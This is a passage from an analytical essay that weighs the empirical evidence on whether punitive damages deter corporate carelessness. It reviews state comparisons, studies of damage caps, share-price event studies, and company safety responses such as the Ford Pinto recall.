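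Luban is most clearly right about product safety. Viscusi says he left out motor vehicles because companies sell them nationwide. He did leave out a separate measure of vehicle deaths, but his measure of total accidental deaths still includes them. In the average state, they made up 17.9 of the 38.1 accidental deaths per 100,000 people. The study's broadest safety measure therefore relies heavily on the type of risk Viscusi meant to exclude, which comes from products designed for the whole country.

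### Other laws and other incentives

Eisenberg argued that the study should have accounted for other differences in states' liability law. Some states limit the size of punitive awards, for example, and some require proof of malice where others require only gross negligence. Viscusi answered that limits on awards would shrink the average effect without reversing it, so states with punitive damages should still be safer. That is true, but a smaller effect is harder to detect, and the study already had little statistical power. These legal differences would create a false result only if they affected safety and were unevenly split between the two groups of states. Because one group has only four states, an uneven split could easily occur by chance.

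The two sides came closest to agreement on regulation. Eisenberg wrote that federal environmental law "does not leave much room for added deterrence" in the areas central to the study. Viscusi agreed and saw this as a reason to abolish punitive damages for environmental harm. Eisenberg also thought that punitive damages had not been shown to play a major role in product liability and medical malpractice. Viscusi answered that, if so, nothing would be lost by abolishing them there.

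The study measured what punitive damages add in industries that already face federal inspectors, reporting rules and ordinary lawsuits. Punitive damages could have a small effect there and a larger one where regulators do little. Luban doubted that regulators do enough even in established industries, and Viscusi himself had documented how few inspections the federal workplace safety agency could carry out. Viscusi replied that the market fills much of the gap. He estimated that employers pay $3 million to $7 million more in wages for each expected death, because workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. But workers can demand it only when they know about the danger, and the economic case for punitive damages is strongest when the danger is concealed.

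### The Exxon grant

Viscusi disclosed the Exxon grant in his first footnote, along with money from two Harvard funds. When Multinational Monitor asked how much Exxon had paid him, he first said he did not remember, and finally that it was "none of your business". He said Exxon's money had covered several projects. Luban praised him for disclosing the grant but said readers should examine work more critically when an interested party has paid for it.

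The Supreme Court went further in its 2008 Valdez decision, declining in a footnote to rely on studies of punitive damages that Exxon had partly funded, according to the ABA Journal's *Souter's 'Great Mystery Footnote' Disses Exxon-Funded Research*.

The grant is a reason to check Viscusi's comparison, but not to ignore it. He published enough of his data for readers to find that New Hampshire was counted twice and to calculate the study's power, and his opponents offered no contrary figures of their own. The funding is more of a concern for the article's policy conclusions, which are stronger than its results support.

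### What the comparison rules out

Viscusi acknowledged in his reply that no statistical test can prove an effect is zero, and that he could say only that the data did not allow him to reject that possibility. A few pages later he stated flatly that "abolishing punitive damages will not sacrifice deterrence". That conclusion does not follow unless the study could have detected any effect large enough to matter.

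If the two groups of states are otherwise comparable, these results rule out some large effects. The four states without punitive damages had 4.1 fewer accidental deaths per 100,000 people, with a margin of error running from 11.4 fewer to 3.3 more. Punitive damages could therefore be preventing up to about 3.3 deaths per 100,000, or 9% of the rate in the states that have them, but probably not more.

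That limit depends on how the states are compared. Reclassifying Louisiana raises it to about 5 deaths per 100,000, or 14%. In the regression with controls, states that had punitive damages and forbade insurance against them had an estimated 1.2 fewer deaths per 100,000 than states without punitive damages, plus or minus about 5.2. That result is compatible with punitive damages preventing as many as 6.5 deaths per 100,000, about a fifth of the four states' rate, or causing as many as 4. None of these limits includes any benefit from companies' nationwide policies, which would reach all the states equally.

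The comparison is therefore good evidence that states do not become dramatically more dangerous without punitive damages, for example by having a third more accidents overall. Michigan and Washington had no wave of chemical accidents or accidental deaths that set them apart from the rest of the country. But the study cannot show whether the threat of punitive damages prevents a twentieth of serious accidents or none, and preventing a twentieth would be enough to justify the awards economically if they did little harm to society. Viscusi thinks they do a great deal of harm, for example by discouraging new products, but the comparison does not measure that either.

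No one appears to have repeated the four-state comparison with later data. Doing so would not help much, because the comparison would still include very few states without punitive damages. Later researchers have instead tracked states as their laws changed. Rubin and Shepherd, for example, found that states that required stronger evidence for punitive damages had fewer accidental deaths, the opposite of what deterrence predicts.

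## What happened when states limited punitive damages

Miceli and Stone count 24 states that capped punitive damages between 1981 and 2007. Many states also raised the standard of proof, for example to clear and convincing evidence. If punitive damages make companies more careful, safety in the states that made these reforms should have worsened relative to states that didn't change their law.

Suppose a state caps punitive damages and its accidental death rate then falls from 30 to 29 per 100,000 people, while the rate in states without a cap falls from 35 to 32 over the same years. The capped state's rate fell by two less, so a researcher would estimate that the cap caused two additional deaths per 100,000 people. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares each state with its own past, so the two groups can start at different rates.

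The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the cap the death rate in the reforming state would have changed by the same amount as in the others. Researchers can't observe that outcome, so they can only check whether death rates in the two groups changed by similar amounts before the reform. If the rates start to diverge two years before a cap takes effect, something other than the cap is probably responsible.

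### When and why states reformed

States did not adopt caps at random. Twelve did so between 1985 and 1989, after insurers had lobbied for limits during a sharp rise in liability premiums. Only one state followed in the next four years. Seven more adopted caps between 1995 and 1998, after heavy publicity about a $2.7 million punitive award against McDonald's over a customer's coffee burns. Miceli and Stone found no clear effect of that case in their statistical model. They also found that states were more likely to adopt a cap when residents were more conservative, there were more legal jobs per person, and unemployment was high.

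States choose when to cap punitive damages, and the conditions at that time can also affect accidental deaths. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) found that each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 0.8% fewer accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles. If a state caps punitive damages during a slump, deaths may therefore rise as the economy recovers, regardless of the cap. Researchers can adjust for unemployment, but not for influences they haven't measured. A state may also cap damages after an unusually bad run of accidents and lawsuits. Accidents would then probably return to normal anyway, and the cap would appear to have saved lives.

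Judges struck down Alabama's cap in 1993 and Ohio's in 1999 on constitutional grounds, so accident trends are unlikely to have determined when the caps ended. This makes it easier to isolate the caps' effect on accidents.

The effect of punitive damages caps is also hard to isolate because states changed other rules at the same time. A legislature that capped punitive damages often limited awards for pain and suffering too, or changed joint and several liability, under which a plaintiff can collect the full damages from any one of several defendants. Rubin and Shepherd found significantly fewer deaths after punitive damages caps when they tested the caps alone, but the effect almost disappeared when they included seven other reforms in the same model. The other reforms may explain the first result, or the reforms may overlap too much for anyone to separate their effects.

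A less obvious problem is that states reformed in different years, which can hide a reform's effect. Suppose a cap makes companies gradually less careful, so that accidents rise by 1% a year for ten years. State A adopts a cap in 1986 and State B in 1991. From 1991 to 1996 accidents rise equally fast in both, so a comparison that uses A as the benchmark for B shows no effect, even though the caps are making both states more dangerous. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review that the Kentucky Hospital Association helped to fund, points out that studies of these reforms rarely address this bias, which economists have understood only recently.

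### Whether the reforms reduced awards

A reform can weaken deterrence only if it reduces what companies expect to pay. Viscusi and McMichael examined verdicts from the Civil Justice Survey and found that caps reduced the size of punitive awards but not the chance that a plaintiff would receive one. States that kept a lower standard of proof had more frequent and larger awards.

Either reform can weaken the owner's incentive to take the precaution in the earlier plant example. If the owner expects a $100 million punitive award in 30% of the cases it loses, the precaution saves it an extra $450,000 a year. A $50 million cap would halve that saving to $225,000. If a stricter standard of proof instead lowered the chance of an award to 20%, whether or not the owner took the precaution, the saving would fall from $450,000 to $300,000.

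But a stricter standard could also strengthen the incentive, if it mainly protected careful companies. Suppose juries had been punishing 30% of careless defendants and 10% of careful ones, and the new standard lowered these figures to 28% and 2%. The precaution's extra saving would rise from $650,000 a year to $680,000, even though the company faced fewer punitive awards overall. Researchers therefore can't tell from verdict counts alone whether a reform weakened deterrence, because the counts don't show which defendants benefited.

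Caps do not reduce most punitive awards. A cap of three times compensatory damages, for example, would have left about three-quarters of the 2005 awards unchanged. Many caps also have exceptions. Yet most studies record only whether a state has a cap, so they count a strict cap the same as one that seldom applies.

Viscusi and McMichael found that reforms reduced the number of blockbuster awards but not their size, the reverse of the usual pattern. This may be partly due to how blockbusters are defined. An award that a cap reduces from $150 million to $60 million no longer counts as one, and the awards that remain above $100 million come disproportionately from cases that no cap limited. Later work by Viscusi and McMichael found that caps restrain smaller awards better, while the Supreme Court's ratio limit restrains larger ones better, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal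 about legal scholarship.

A cap could also affect settlements. Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice*, studied more than 100,000 malpractice settlement payments from 1991 to 1998. Caps on pain and suffering damages reduced the number of payments each year, but Miceli and Stone report that he found no significant effect of caps on punitive damages. This is unsurprising, because plaintiffs seldom request punitive damages in malpractice cases. The result suggests that a punitive damages cap changes a typical doctor's expected liability very little, so any large effect of such caps on medical care would need explaining.

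### Accidental deaths

Rubin and Shepherd used official death records for every state from 1981 to 2000. Their main measure was accidental deaths excluding motor vehicle deaths, about 19 per 100,000 people a year. They adjusted for income, unemployment, age, race, alcohol consumption and hospital beds, as well as for lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country.

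In a simple comparison without these adjustments, death rates in states that adopted punitive damages caps fell about 2.5 percentage points further than rates elsewhere from the year before the cap to the year after. But in the typical adopting state, deaths had risen the year before adoption, so part of this improvement could have been a return to normal. In the full model, caps were associated with about 0.5% fewer deaths, well within the range of chance (the coefficient on the logarithm of the death rate was −0.005, with a standard error of 0.011).

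A stricter standard of proof was associated with about 2.6% fewer deaths (coefficient −0.026, standard error 0.009). This result is statistically significant and contradicts the simplest prediction of deterrence theory, but it did not hold in every version of the model that Rubin and Shepherd tried.

| Version of the model | Change in deaths with a punitive damages cap (95% range) | Change in deaths with a stricter standard of proof (95% range) |
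|---|---|---|
| Main model | −0.5% (−2.6% to +1.7%) | −2.6% (−4.3% to −0.8%) |
| Motor vehicle deaths included | −1.5% (−3.0% to +0.1%) | +0.4% (−1.0% to +1.8%) |
| Separate trend for each state | −0.4% (−2.7% to +2.0%) | +0.9% (−0.9% to +2.7%) |
| Adjusted for states' choice to reform | −23% (−30% to −15%) | −22% (−31% to −12%) |

(The percentages and ranges come from converting the published coefficients and standard errors.)

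The third row, which matters most for the parallel trends assumption, allows each state's death rate to follow its own trend. The benefit of a stricter standard then disappears, possibly because deaths were already falling faster in the states that adopted one. Separate trends can also hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so this result does not prove that the reform did nothing. But it is a good reason not to conclude that making punitive damages harder to win saves lives.

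For the last row, Rubin and Shepherd tried to correct for self-selection. They looked for influences that make a state more likely to reform but do not otherwise affect accidental deaths, and used the Republican share of the state legislature and the share of the population working in the legal profession. Both could easily be related to accidents in other ways, for example through safety regulation or the growth of cities. The results are also too large to believe. The same method implies that reforming the interest added to damages before judgment reduced accidental deaths by 58%.

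Rubin and Shepherd estimate that six kinds of reform together led to a net 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000. Caps on punitive damages are not among the six. The stricter standard of proof accounts for an estimated 11,800 fewer deaths, with a 95% range of about 3,800 to 20,000. This estimate depends on the main model being right.

Punitive damages caps probably did not increase these deaths by more than about 3%. In Rubin and Shepherd's analysis, a change of about 2% would have been statistically significant, or about 3% after they allowed for the similarity of a state's death rate from one year to the next. In Viscusi's comparison of states with and without punitive damages, a difference had to reach nearly a quarter of total deaths to be significant.

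A smaller increase would still matter, and it might be all we should expect. If egregious corporate conduct caused one in ten of these deaths, as in the earlier example, caps that made such deaths 10% more common would raise the total by only 1%. Falls caused 22% of the deaths, poisonings 17%, drownings 10%, and the adverse effects of medical care or drugs only 6%.

In a 2012 article, Daniel Carvell, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod also studied accidental deaths. *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand 2016) reports that they found no significant effect of punitive damages caps. It gives no coefficient for caps, so it does not show how large an effect the study could have missed. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod did find fewer deaths after states limited joint and several liability, but Rubin and Shepherd did not. This disagreement over a reform that many states adopted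 shows how much these results depend on the data and the model.

### Childbirth

Births provide much more data than industrial accidents. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) used a 10% sample of 1989–2001 birth records from states whose liability law changed in that period. They adjusted for the mother's county, age and education, among other things, and allowed for a different trend in each state.

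Currie and MacLeod found that caps on damages raised the rate of Caesarean sections by roughly 5%. Many people assume that doctors perform too many Caesareans because they fear lawsuits, in which case caps should have lowered the rate. Currie and MacLeod attribute the increase to doctors' other incentives. Fees for a Caesarean are about twice those for a normal delivery, and the operation can take less of the doctor's time. When a patient's need is borderline, fear of a lawsuit over an unnecessary operation may hold the doctor back, and a cap reduces that fear.

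It is unclear whether punitive damages caps had this effect. Currie and MacLeod's abstract attributes it only to caps on pain and suffering damages. But elsewhere they describe the effect of punitive damages caps on Caesareans as robust, and report that Caesareans and preventable complications both declined after punitive damages caps ended. Courtemanche and Garuccio's review classifies the study's published version (2008) as finding no evidence that punitive damages caps affected Caesareans. Most of the other studies in the review also found no effect, though one found an increase in Caesareans among lower-risk pregnancies.

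Caesareans are also a poor measure of safety, because an extra operation may protect some patients but needlessly endanger others. Currie and MacLeod found no effect of any of the reforms on newborns' health scores. Injuries during delivery are closer to what deterrence is supposed to prevent. The review describes a 2013 study by Toshiaki Iizuka, which found that such injuries to mothers or babies became more common after punitive damages caps. That result is evidence of deterrence, but two other studies, including Currie and MacLeod's, found no effect of these caps on complications of childbirth.

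Doctors also respond to lawsuits for different reasons than companies do. Malpractice insurance pays nearly all claims in full, and insurers set premiums by specialty and area, not by the individual doctor's record. Currie and MacLeod therefore argue that doctors mainly fear the suit itself, which takes time, causes distress and can harm their reputation. Any payment goes into a national database that hospitals can search. If they are right, a cap affects doctors mostly by making fewer lawsuits worth filing. A large company may care less about another lawsuit and more about how much it could have to pay.

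### Toxic emissions

Factory emissions depend much more directly on companies' decisions. Marchand studied them in a graduate essay for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The essay was not peer-reviewed by a journal. He used the Toxic Release Inventory to compare releases per facility in 49 states from 1991 to 2012, excluding Louisiana because its legal system is different.

| Timing relative to the cap | Estimated difference in toxic releases per facility (95% range) |
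|---|---|
| Three years before | +9% (−6% to +27%) |
| Two years before | +18% (+2% to +36%) |
| Two years after | +52% (+33% to +75%) |
| Three years after | +61% (+41% to +85%) |

(Marchand's coefficients for the last two rows are 0.421 and 0.479, with standard errors of 0.071 and 0.070.)

There are several reasons to doubt these estimates, which imply that punitive damages strongly influence pollution. The coefficient for two years before the cap is 0.164, with a standard error of 0.075. Marchand calls it insignificant, but it is 2.2 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold for significance. Releases may therefore have been rising in these states before the caps existed. He also reports no significant effect one year after a cap. He suggests that companies need time to learn the new rules, but that would more naturally produce a gradual increase than a sudden jump of about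 50% in the second year.

The ranges in the table are probably too narrow. Marchand had 1,029 observations, but they came from only 49 states, and probably fewer than 20 of those adopted a cap during the period. A state's releases in one year are similar to its releases in the next, so a new year adds less information than a new state would. Currie and MacLeod corrected for this by grouping their errors by state, but Marchand does not mention doing so.

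Changes in reporting could also explain some of the increase. In 1998, within three years of several of the caps, the Environmental Protection Agency began to require reports from mines and power plants. Marchand does not say whether he kept the list of industries constant. If he did not, reported releases would jump in states with large mines, whatever their liability law. A cap might also make companies less reluctant to report high releases, because plaintiffs can use these self-reported figures in court.

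The effect also seems too large to believe. Caps reduce awards that companies seldom face, and federal rules restrict many of the same emissions. A rise of 5% might be plausible, but it would be smaller than the standard error of Marchand's estimates. His essay is better treated as a reason to study the question with data on individual factories, which he was planning to collect, than as a measure of how much punitive damages reduce pollution.

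### Why the results point in different directions

Rubin and Shepherd suggest why limits on liability might save lives. Many defendants sell things that reduce risk, such as medicines, safety equipment and emergency care. If the threat of lawsuits raises their prices or drives suppliers away, people go without protection. Rubin and Shepherd cite research in which lower liability costs led to cheaper vaccines and prescription drugs. People may also take more care when they expect less compensation after an accident.

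This argument is reasonable for medicine, but most of the evidence for it concerns other reforms. Courtemanche and Garuccio found many studies in which caps on pain and suffering damages increased the number of doctors. The one study they cite on punitive damages caps found no effect on the number of doctors. The argument is also weak for a chemical plant, where greater output usually means more exposure to danger. A limit on punitive damages could therefore make people safer by keeping a useful vaccine on the market and less safe by encouraging a factory to postpone repairs. A total count of accidental deaths would combine the two effects.

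Companies with nationwide policies complicate both before-and-after studies and comparisons of states at one time. Rubin and Shepherd cite a survey of product liability cases involving more than one state, in which 76% applied the law of a state connected to the plaintiff. A manufacturer's exposure therefore depends mainly on where its customers live, so a cap in one state hardly changes it. Before-and-after studies work better for factories, hospitals and nursing homes, because the people they injure usually live nearby.

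Marchand's study measures the outcome most relevant to corporate safety, but it is the weakest of the studies. His results suggest that companies became less careful after caps, but his method cannot support an effect as large as the one he found. Rubin and Shepherd's better data make a large rise in accidental deaths after caps unlikely, but they could easily miss a serious change in the few deaths that companies' worst conduct causes. The research on childbirth suggests that liability rules can influence professionals' decisions, though mainly rules other than those on punitive damages.

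None of the limits in these studies removed the threat of punitive damages altogether. A company in a state with a cap may still have to pay several times the harm it did, and its managers may not notice that the maximum has fallen. The lack of a clear effect is therefore better evidence about small changes to the threat than about whether the threat deters companies at all.

Researchers have fewer recent reforms to study. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that states made most changes to their liability rules before 2005 and relatively few between 2010 and 2020. One exception is Missouri, which raised the standard of proof for punitive damages to clear and convincing evidence in 2020. Comparing injuries at the same companies' sites in Missouri and in neighboring states, before and after 2020, would avoid many of the problems with statewide death rates, although a result from a single state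 could still be a coincidence.

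## What companies did after punitive verdicts

Some researchers have followed companies that were sued, rather than comparing states, to see what a verdict cost their shareholders and whether the companies made their products safer afterwards.

### Measuring the loss from share prices

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher first works out how the company's shares normally move with the stock market, using several months of prices from before the news:

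*r* = *α* + *βR* + *ε*

Here *r* is the daily return on the company's shares, *R* is the return on the market, and *β* measures how strongly the shares follow the market. The constant *α* is the shares' usual drift, and *ε* is the part of the return that the market does not explain. The abnormal return is the actual return when the news comes out minus the return the equation predicts. If *β* is 1.2, *α* is zero, and the market falls 1% on the day of a verdict, the equation predicts that the shares will fall 1.2%. If they fall 2%, the abnormal return is −0.8%, a loss of $80 million for a company worth $10 billion.

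An event study of verdicts can understate what a lawsuit cost a company, because share prices respond only to surprises. If investors already saw a 50% chance of a verdict that would cost $100 million, the company's market value was $50 million lower before the jury returned, and losing the case removes only the other $50 million.

### Verdicts against car makers

*Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (Garber and Adams, 1998) examines 64 injury verdicts against American car makers from 1985 to 1996 and 116 verdicts in the companies' favor. Thirteen of the 64 verdicts included punitive damages, and the average total award was $13.4 million. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and RAND's Institute for Civil Justice funded the study.

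Share prices moved in the opposite direction from what would be expected. Over the two trading days after a verdict against them, the companies' value rose by an average of $25 million more than the overall market's movement would predict, and after a verdict in their favor, it fell by $48 million.

Both averages could easily be due to chance, because car makers are so large that their value swings by hundreds of millions of dollars in two days for other reasons. The standard deviation of the change after a lost case was $558 million. With 64 verdicts, the standard error of the average is about $70 million, so the result is compatible with anything from an average loss of $111 million to an average gain of $162 million. The study would probably have missed a loss five times the size of the award.

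Garber and Adams also tested whether larger awards led to larger losses for shareholders. Among the 59 verdicts below $30 million, they found no consistent relationship. Between about $25 million and $75 million, each extra $1 million in damages appeared to cost shareholders $20 million, but this pattern came almost entirely from the four verdicts above $50 million. For a given total award, shareholder losses were about $380 million smaller when the award included punitive damages. Garber and Adams found an effect this large implausible, though investors might reasonably worry less about punitive damages because judges often cut them.

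They then compared sales of 61 car models in the month after a verdict with forecasts. Sales averaged 1 to 2% below forecast, but the more accurate forecast had a margin of error of about six percentage points. Many buyers had probably never heard of the verdict. RAND's *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1999) found almost no articles about 259 verdicts that car makers won. Coverage of the cases they lost depended partly on the size of the award, the injuries and the car's recall history. Garber and Adams report that punitive damages greatly increased coverage, so publicity may be one way such awards hurt a company.

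The economist Daniel Rubinfeld, commenting on the paper, warned against concluding that product liability does not deter. Investors may have allowed for a defeat before the verdict, and companies may settle the cases that would hurt them most. Sam Peltzman, the other commentator, thought that most verdicts did cost car makers little and that a few disasters accounted for most of the cost.

His example was A. H. Robins, which recalled its Dalkon Shield contraceptive over alleged health risks. In 1985 he and Gregg Jarrell had found that Robins's shares lost far more value than the recall had cost the company in nearly a decade, so investors seemed to have overreacted. Soon afterwards a class action forced Robins into bankruptcy, which showed that investors had underestimated the cost. A study of typical verdicts will usually miss losses like that one. Garber and Adams had only two awards above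 $100 million, far too few to show how companies fare after awards of that size.

### Lawsuits that made the news

Karpoff and Lott (1999) found larger effects in *On the Determinants and Importance of Punitive Damage Awards*, which looked at many industries and at lawsuits with press coverage. The 1998 working-paper version describes 1,979 suits that sought punitive damages from publicly traded companies between 1985 and mid-1996. Karpoff and Lott had share prices for 1,249 of them and found news reports on 351.

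| First news report | Lawsuits | Average abnormal return over two days | Median change in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit coming or pending | 80 | −1.02% | −$2.4 million |
| Company lost at trial | 193 | −0.62% | −$8.5 million |
| Company won at trial | 15 | −0.36% | −$1.1 million |
| Settlement | 4 | −2.43% | −$1.9 million |
| Good news for the company after a verdict | 18 | +1.29% | +$3.4 million |
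| All reports, including types not listed | 351 | −0.45% | −$2.9 million |

The falls in value for pending suits and lost trials are statistically significant, as is the overall average. Companies that lost at trial had a median loss in value of $8.5 million, compared with a median award of $6.9 million. If investors had expected a 50% chance of defeat, the full loss would be $17 million, about $10 million more than the award. Karpoff and Lott attribute this excess to damaged reputation, which can lead customers to buy less or employees to demand higher pay, for example.

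Their case-by-case comparison supports this much less clearly. Across 231 lawsuits, the average company lost $6.9 million in value, and the average award or settlement was $12.2 million. The loss exceeded the award by a median of only $2 million. Karpoff and Lott also left out 41 lawsuits with extreme ratios of award to change in company value. In all of them, the company lost less than half the award or gained value, so including them would lower the median, perhaps to below zero.

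The evidence is weakest for product liability, where the median loss in value across the 54 cases was $1.7 million and the median award was $11.6 million. Business negligence cases had the largest apparent damage to reputation, with losses in value exceeding awards by a median of $22 million. That category includes the Exxon Valdez award, but also many disputes unrelated to safety.

Even if a company's share value does fall by more than the award, the excess need not come from damage to its reputation. A car maker may face dozens of suits over the same alleged defect, and Garber and Adams point out that a few trials can determine how much it pays to settle the rest. Investors who hear of one defeat may therefore raise their estimate of the total cost. The cause of the excess hardly matters for deterrence, because the company loses more than the award either way, but it does matter for deciding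 whether punitive damages are responsible for the loss. Karpoff and Lott found no significant relationship between the fall in share price and the size of the punitive award, and they did not compare suits that sought punitive damages with ones that sought only compensation.

An earlier study may help explain why their results differ from those for car makers. Viscusi and Hersch (1990), in *The Market Response to Product Safety Litigation*, examined 29 product liability suits that the *Wall Street Journal* covered. Share prices fell further when the suit involved bodily injury or the *Journal*'s report was long. The *Journal* covered only five of Garber and Adams's 64 verdicts. News coverage may itself lower share prices, or editors may choose the suits that matter most to investors.

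Karpoff and Lott also looked at a failed attempt in Congress to cap punitive damages. The market as a whole did not respond significantly to any of eight events in the bill's history. Shares of companies with unresolved punitive suits did seem to respond, rising by an abnormal 0.6% when the House passed the bill in March 1995 and falling by 1.0% six days later, when a headline called it "all but dead" in the Senate. But the bill would have applied only to suits filed after it became law, so it could not have helped these companies in their pending cases. Their shares also rose when the House failed to override President Clinton's veto, which should have been bad news, although by then the sample had shrunk from 125 companies to eight.

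### Whether reputation makes punitive damages unnecessary

Karpoff and Lott argue that a company's reputation already protects the people who deal with it. Customers will pay more for a reliable product, and a company that cheats them loses business. If courts add punitive damages to that loss, the company may spend more on quality than its customers think it is worth. Their example is *BMW v. Gore*, in which a buyer sued over repainted bodywork. They make an exception for harm to outsiders, such as damage from an oil spill, because the victims cannot take their business elsewhere.

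Polinsky and Shavell (2010) similarly conclude that product liability in general is often unwarranted for products where market forces and regulation are relatively strong, partly because getting a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

This argument depends on customers finding out about the danger. Karpoff and Lott reply that if customers value such information enough, a company will gain by convincing customers that they will hear about problems. That is hard to believe of a company that is hiding a defect. The argument also does not apply to people who live next to a chemical plant and buy nothing from it.

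### Safety changes after a verdict

The most direct evidence on product design is a count of what companies did after punitive verdicts against them. A speech published by the law firm Leesfield reports that 190 of 252 defendants outside asbestos litigation, or 75%, took some safety step after the litigation. In 80% of these cases, the defendant strengthened warnings, added safety features or withdrew the product soon after the lawsuit. The figures probably come from Rustad's survey of product liability awards. *Punitive Damages in Products Liability Revisited (1991-2024)* (Rustad, 2025) revisits the subject with more recent awards.

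The count shows that most of these companies made changes after the verdict, but it has no comparison group. A company whose product has maimed people has many reasons to change it, and some of the 190 would have done so without a punitive award. If 70% of companies with similar defects and no punitive award also made changes, the award would explain only 5 percentage points of the 75%, whereas if 30% did, it would explain 45.

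The Ford Pinto shows how hard it is to tell. The dates are well known:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1977 | *Mother Jones* magazine publicizes its investigation of fires in Pintos |
| September 1977 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opens a formal investigation |
| February 1978 | A California jury awards $125 million in punitive damages |
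| May 1978 | The regulator makes an initial finding that the car has a safety defect |
| June 1978 | Ford recalls about 1.5 million cars to modify the fuel system |

A count like the one above would include this recall, which came only four months after the verdict. But the regulator began investigating before the trial, and Ford acted a month after the initial finding, when it faced a possible compulsory recall. Since the 1977 model year, new cars had also been required to meet a federal standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions, so part of the improvement came before the verdict.

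The award may still have contributed to the recall. Garber and Adams describe a typical sequence in which a large verdict attracts publicity, victims' groups and lawyers press the regulator to act, and a recall follows. If that happened here, the verdict and the regulator both caused the recall, and nobody can say how much the punitive damages contributed.

A better test would compare companies that lost similar cases with and without punitive damages. Juries sometimes disagree about nearly identical conduct, as they did in the two Alabama trials of BMW. When chance determines which companies juries punish, the others make a good comparison group. If the punished companies fixed their products sooner, the punitive award would be a likely cause. This test would miss companies that improved their products because they saw someone else lose. It would also be a poor measure of prevention, since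 a company that acts only after a verdict was not deterred by the threat of one.

### What manufacturers say

Interviews can reveal decisions that never led to a lawsuit, including precautions that appear in no court record. For RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers about the pressures to design safer products. But an official may not know why colleagues approved a design, or may have reason to exaggerate the company's concern for safety or the burden of lawsuits.

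Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, combined interviews at three large drug companies with simulations and other evidence. He found that liability encouraged companies to invest in safer designs for medical devices, but also led them to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial. A withdrawal can count as a safety step in a survey like the one above, even if it leaves patients worse off.

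These findings concern liability as a whole. Companies fear punitive damages as part of a total bill that includes compensation and legal fees, and few could say which part determined a decision. In *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), Garber expects the effects to differ greatly between industries and calls the system "haphazard" as a deterrent.

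Managers may also respond more strongly than the typical cost would justify. Garber and Adams cite psychological research in which people overestimated the frequency of events that came easily to mind, and interviews in which executives thought about risk mainly in terms of the worst case. If so, a famous verdict against one company could lead another to change a design, even though ordinary verdicts barely affect share prices. The resulting caution might be poorly targeted, since Garber and Adams describe product liability as affecting good and bad decisions alike.

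### Withdrawn products and less innovation

Peltzman cites a study of childhood vaccines that attributed nearly all of the wholesale price to liability costs. Liability can also discourage companies from innovating. François Castaing, then Chrysler's vice president for vehicle engineering, wrote in 1994 that engineers hesitated to pursue radical designs because these were hard to defend in court. According to Garber and Adams, he added that engineers were slow to improve existing designs because a jury might take the improvement as proof that the old version was defective.

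A car company's lawyer told Garber or Adams in confidence that many engineers at his company shared this last worry, although most states bar plaintiffs from using improvements as evidence this way. The engineers were responding to what they believed about the law, so changing the law might not change their behavior.

According to a book from National Academy Press, some people in the 1990s cited record research spending in certain industries as proof that liability had done no harm, while others cited companies that had moved research money elsewhere or dropped whole product lines. Neither observation shows whether liability did harm, because research spending might have risen faster without the lawsuits, and companies drop product lines for many reasons. Companies can also respond to liability without making anything safer, by restructuring so that the part facing lawsuits owns little.

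### The penalty for writing down a risk analysis

In Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors punished companies for weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Garber and Adams report wide agreement that evidence of such balancing makes punitive damages especially likely in real trials, because plaintiffs' lawyers can present it as trading lives for dollars. The Manhattan Institute's *Punitive Damages and the Public Interest*, a notice for a talk by Viscusi, summarizes his conclusion that large awards may undermine companies' ability to balance risks and costs.

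The hypothetical plant described earlier shows how this could discourage written analysis. Each year it has a 2.5% chance of an accident that leads to liability. Suppose a jury would add $100 million in punitive damages in 10% of those cases if the company had never analyzed the risk, and in 30% if the plaintiff's lawyer could produce a memo explaining why the company had rejected a precaution. The memo then adds $500,000 a year to the company's expected liability (2.5% × 20 percentage points × $100 million). The company is better off without a written analysis unless it expects the analysis to save it more than that, so it may miss a cheap precaution that the analysis would have revealed.

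The company could also buy the precaution, so that the memo would record a decision to spend the money. Supporters of punitive damages would want this if the precaution is worth its cost. But if it costs $4 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm, the company would be wasting $1 million a year to avoid looking callous.

Viscusi's experiments measured how jurors behave, and the evidence about companies is mostly testimony. Castaing wrote that engineers avoided "honest and critical evaluation" of their own vehicles because they feared a plaintiff's lawyer would quote internal documents out of context. He was in a good position to know, but he worked for a company that stood to gain from weaker liability laws, and he was describing product liability in general. Stronger evidence would have to come from companies' own files. Researchers could, for example, count written safety analyses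 before and after a large punitive verdict, both at the company that lost and at competitors making similar products. But a drop in the count would not prove that engineers had stopped thinking about risk, since they might have moved the discussion to meetings where nobody took notes.

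## How hazardous businesses respond to other kinds of liability

Most studies of punitive damages find no clear effect on safety, and one possible reason is that companies give little thought to liability of any kind. Other liability rules allow a better test of that explanation, because they apply to thousands of businesses and some of them changed suddenly. Studies of these rules show whether companies act differently when the law changes what they can expect to pay, and whether that makes anyone safer, though none of them measures punitive damages.

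### Clean-up costs and parent companies

Under the 1980 Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Clean-ups of sites on the agency's priority list cost $43 million on average. The polluter is often a subsidiary, and its parent company normally risks only what it has invested in the subsidiary. This raises the question of whether the parent must pay for the clean-up if the subsidiary cannot.

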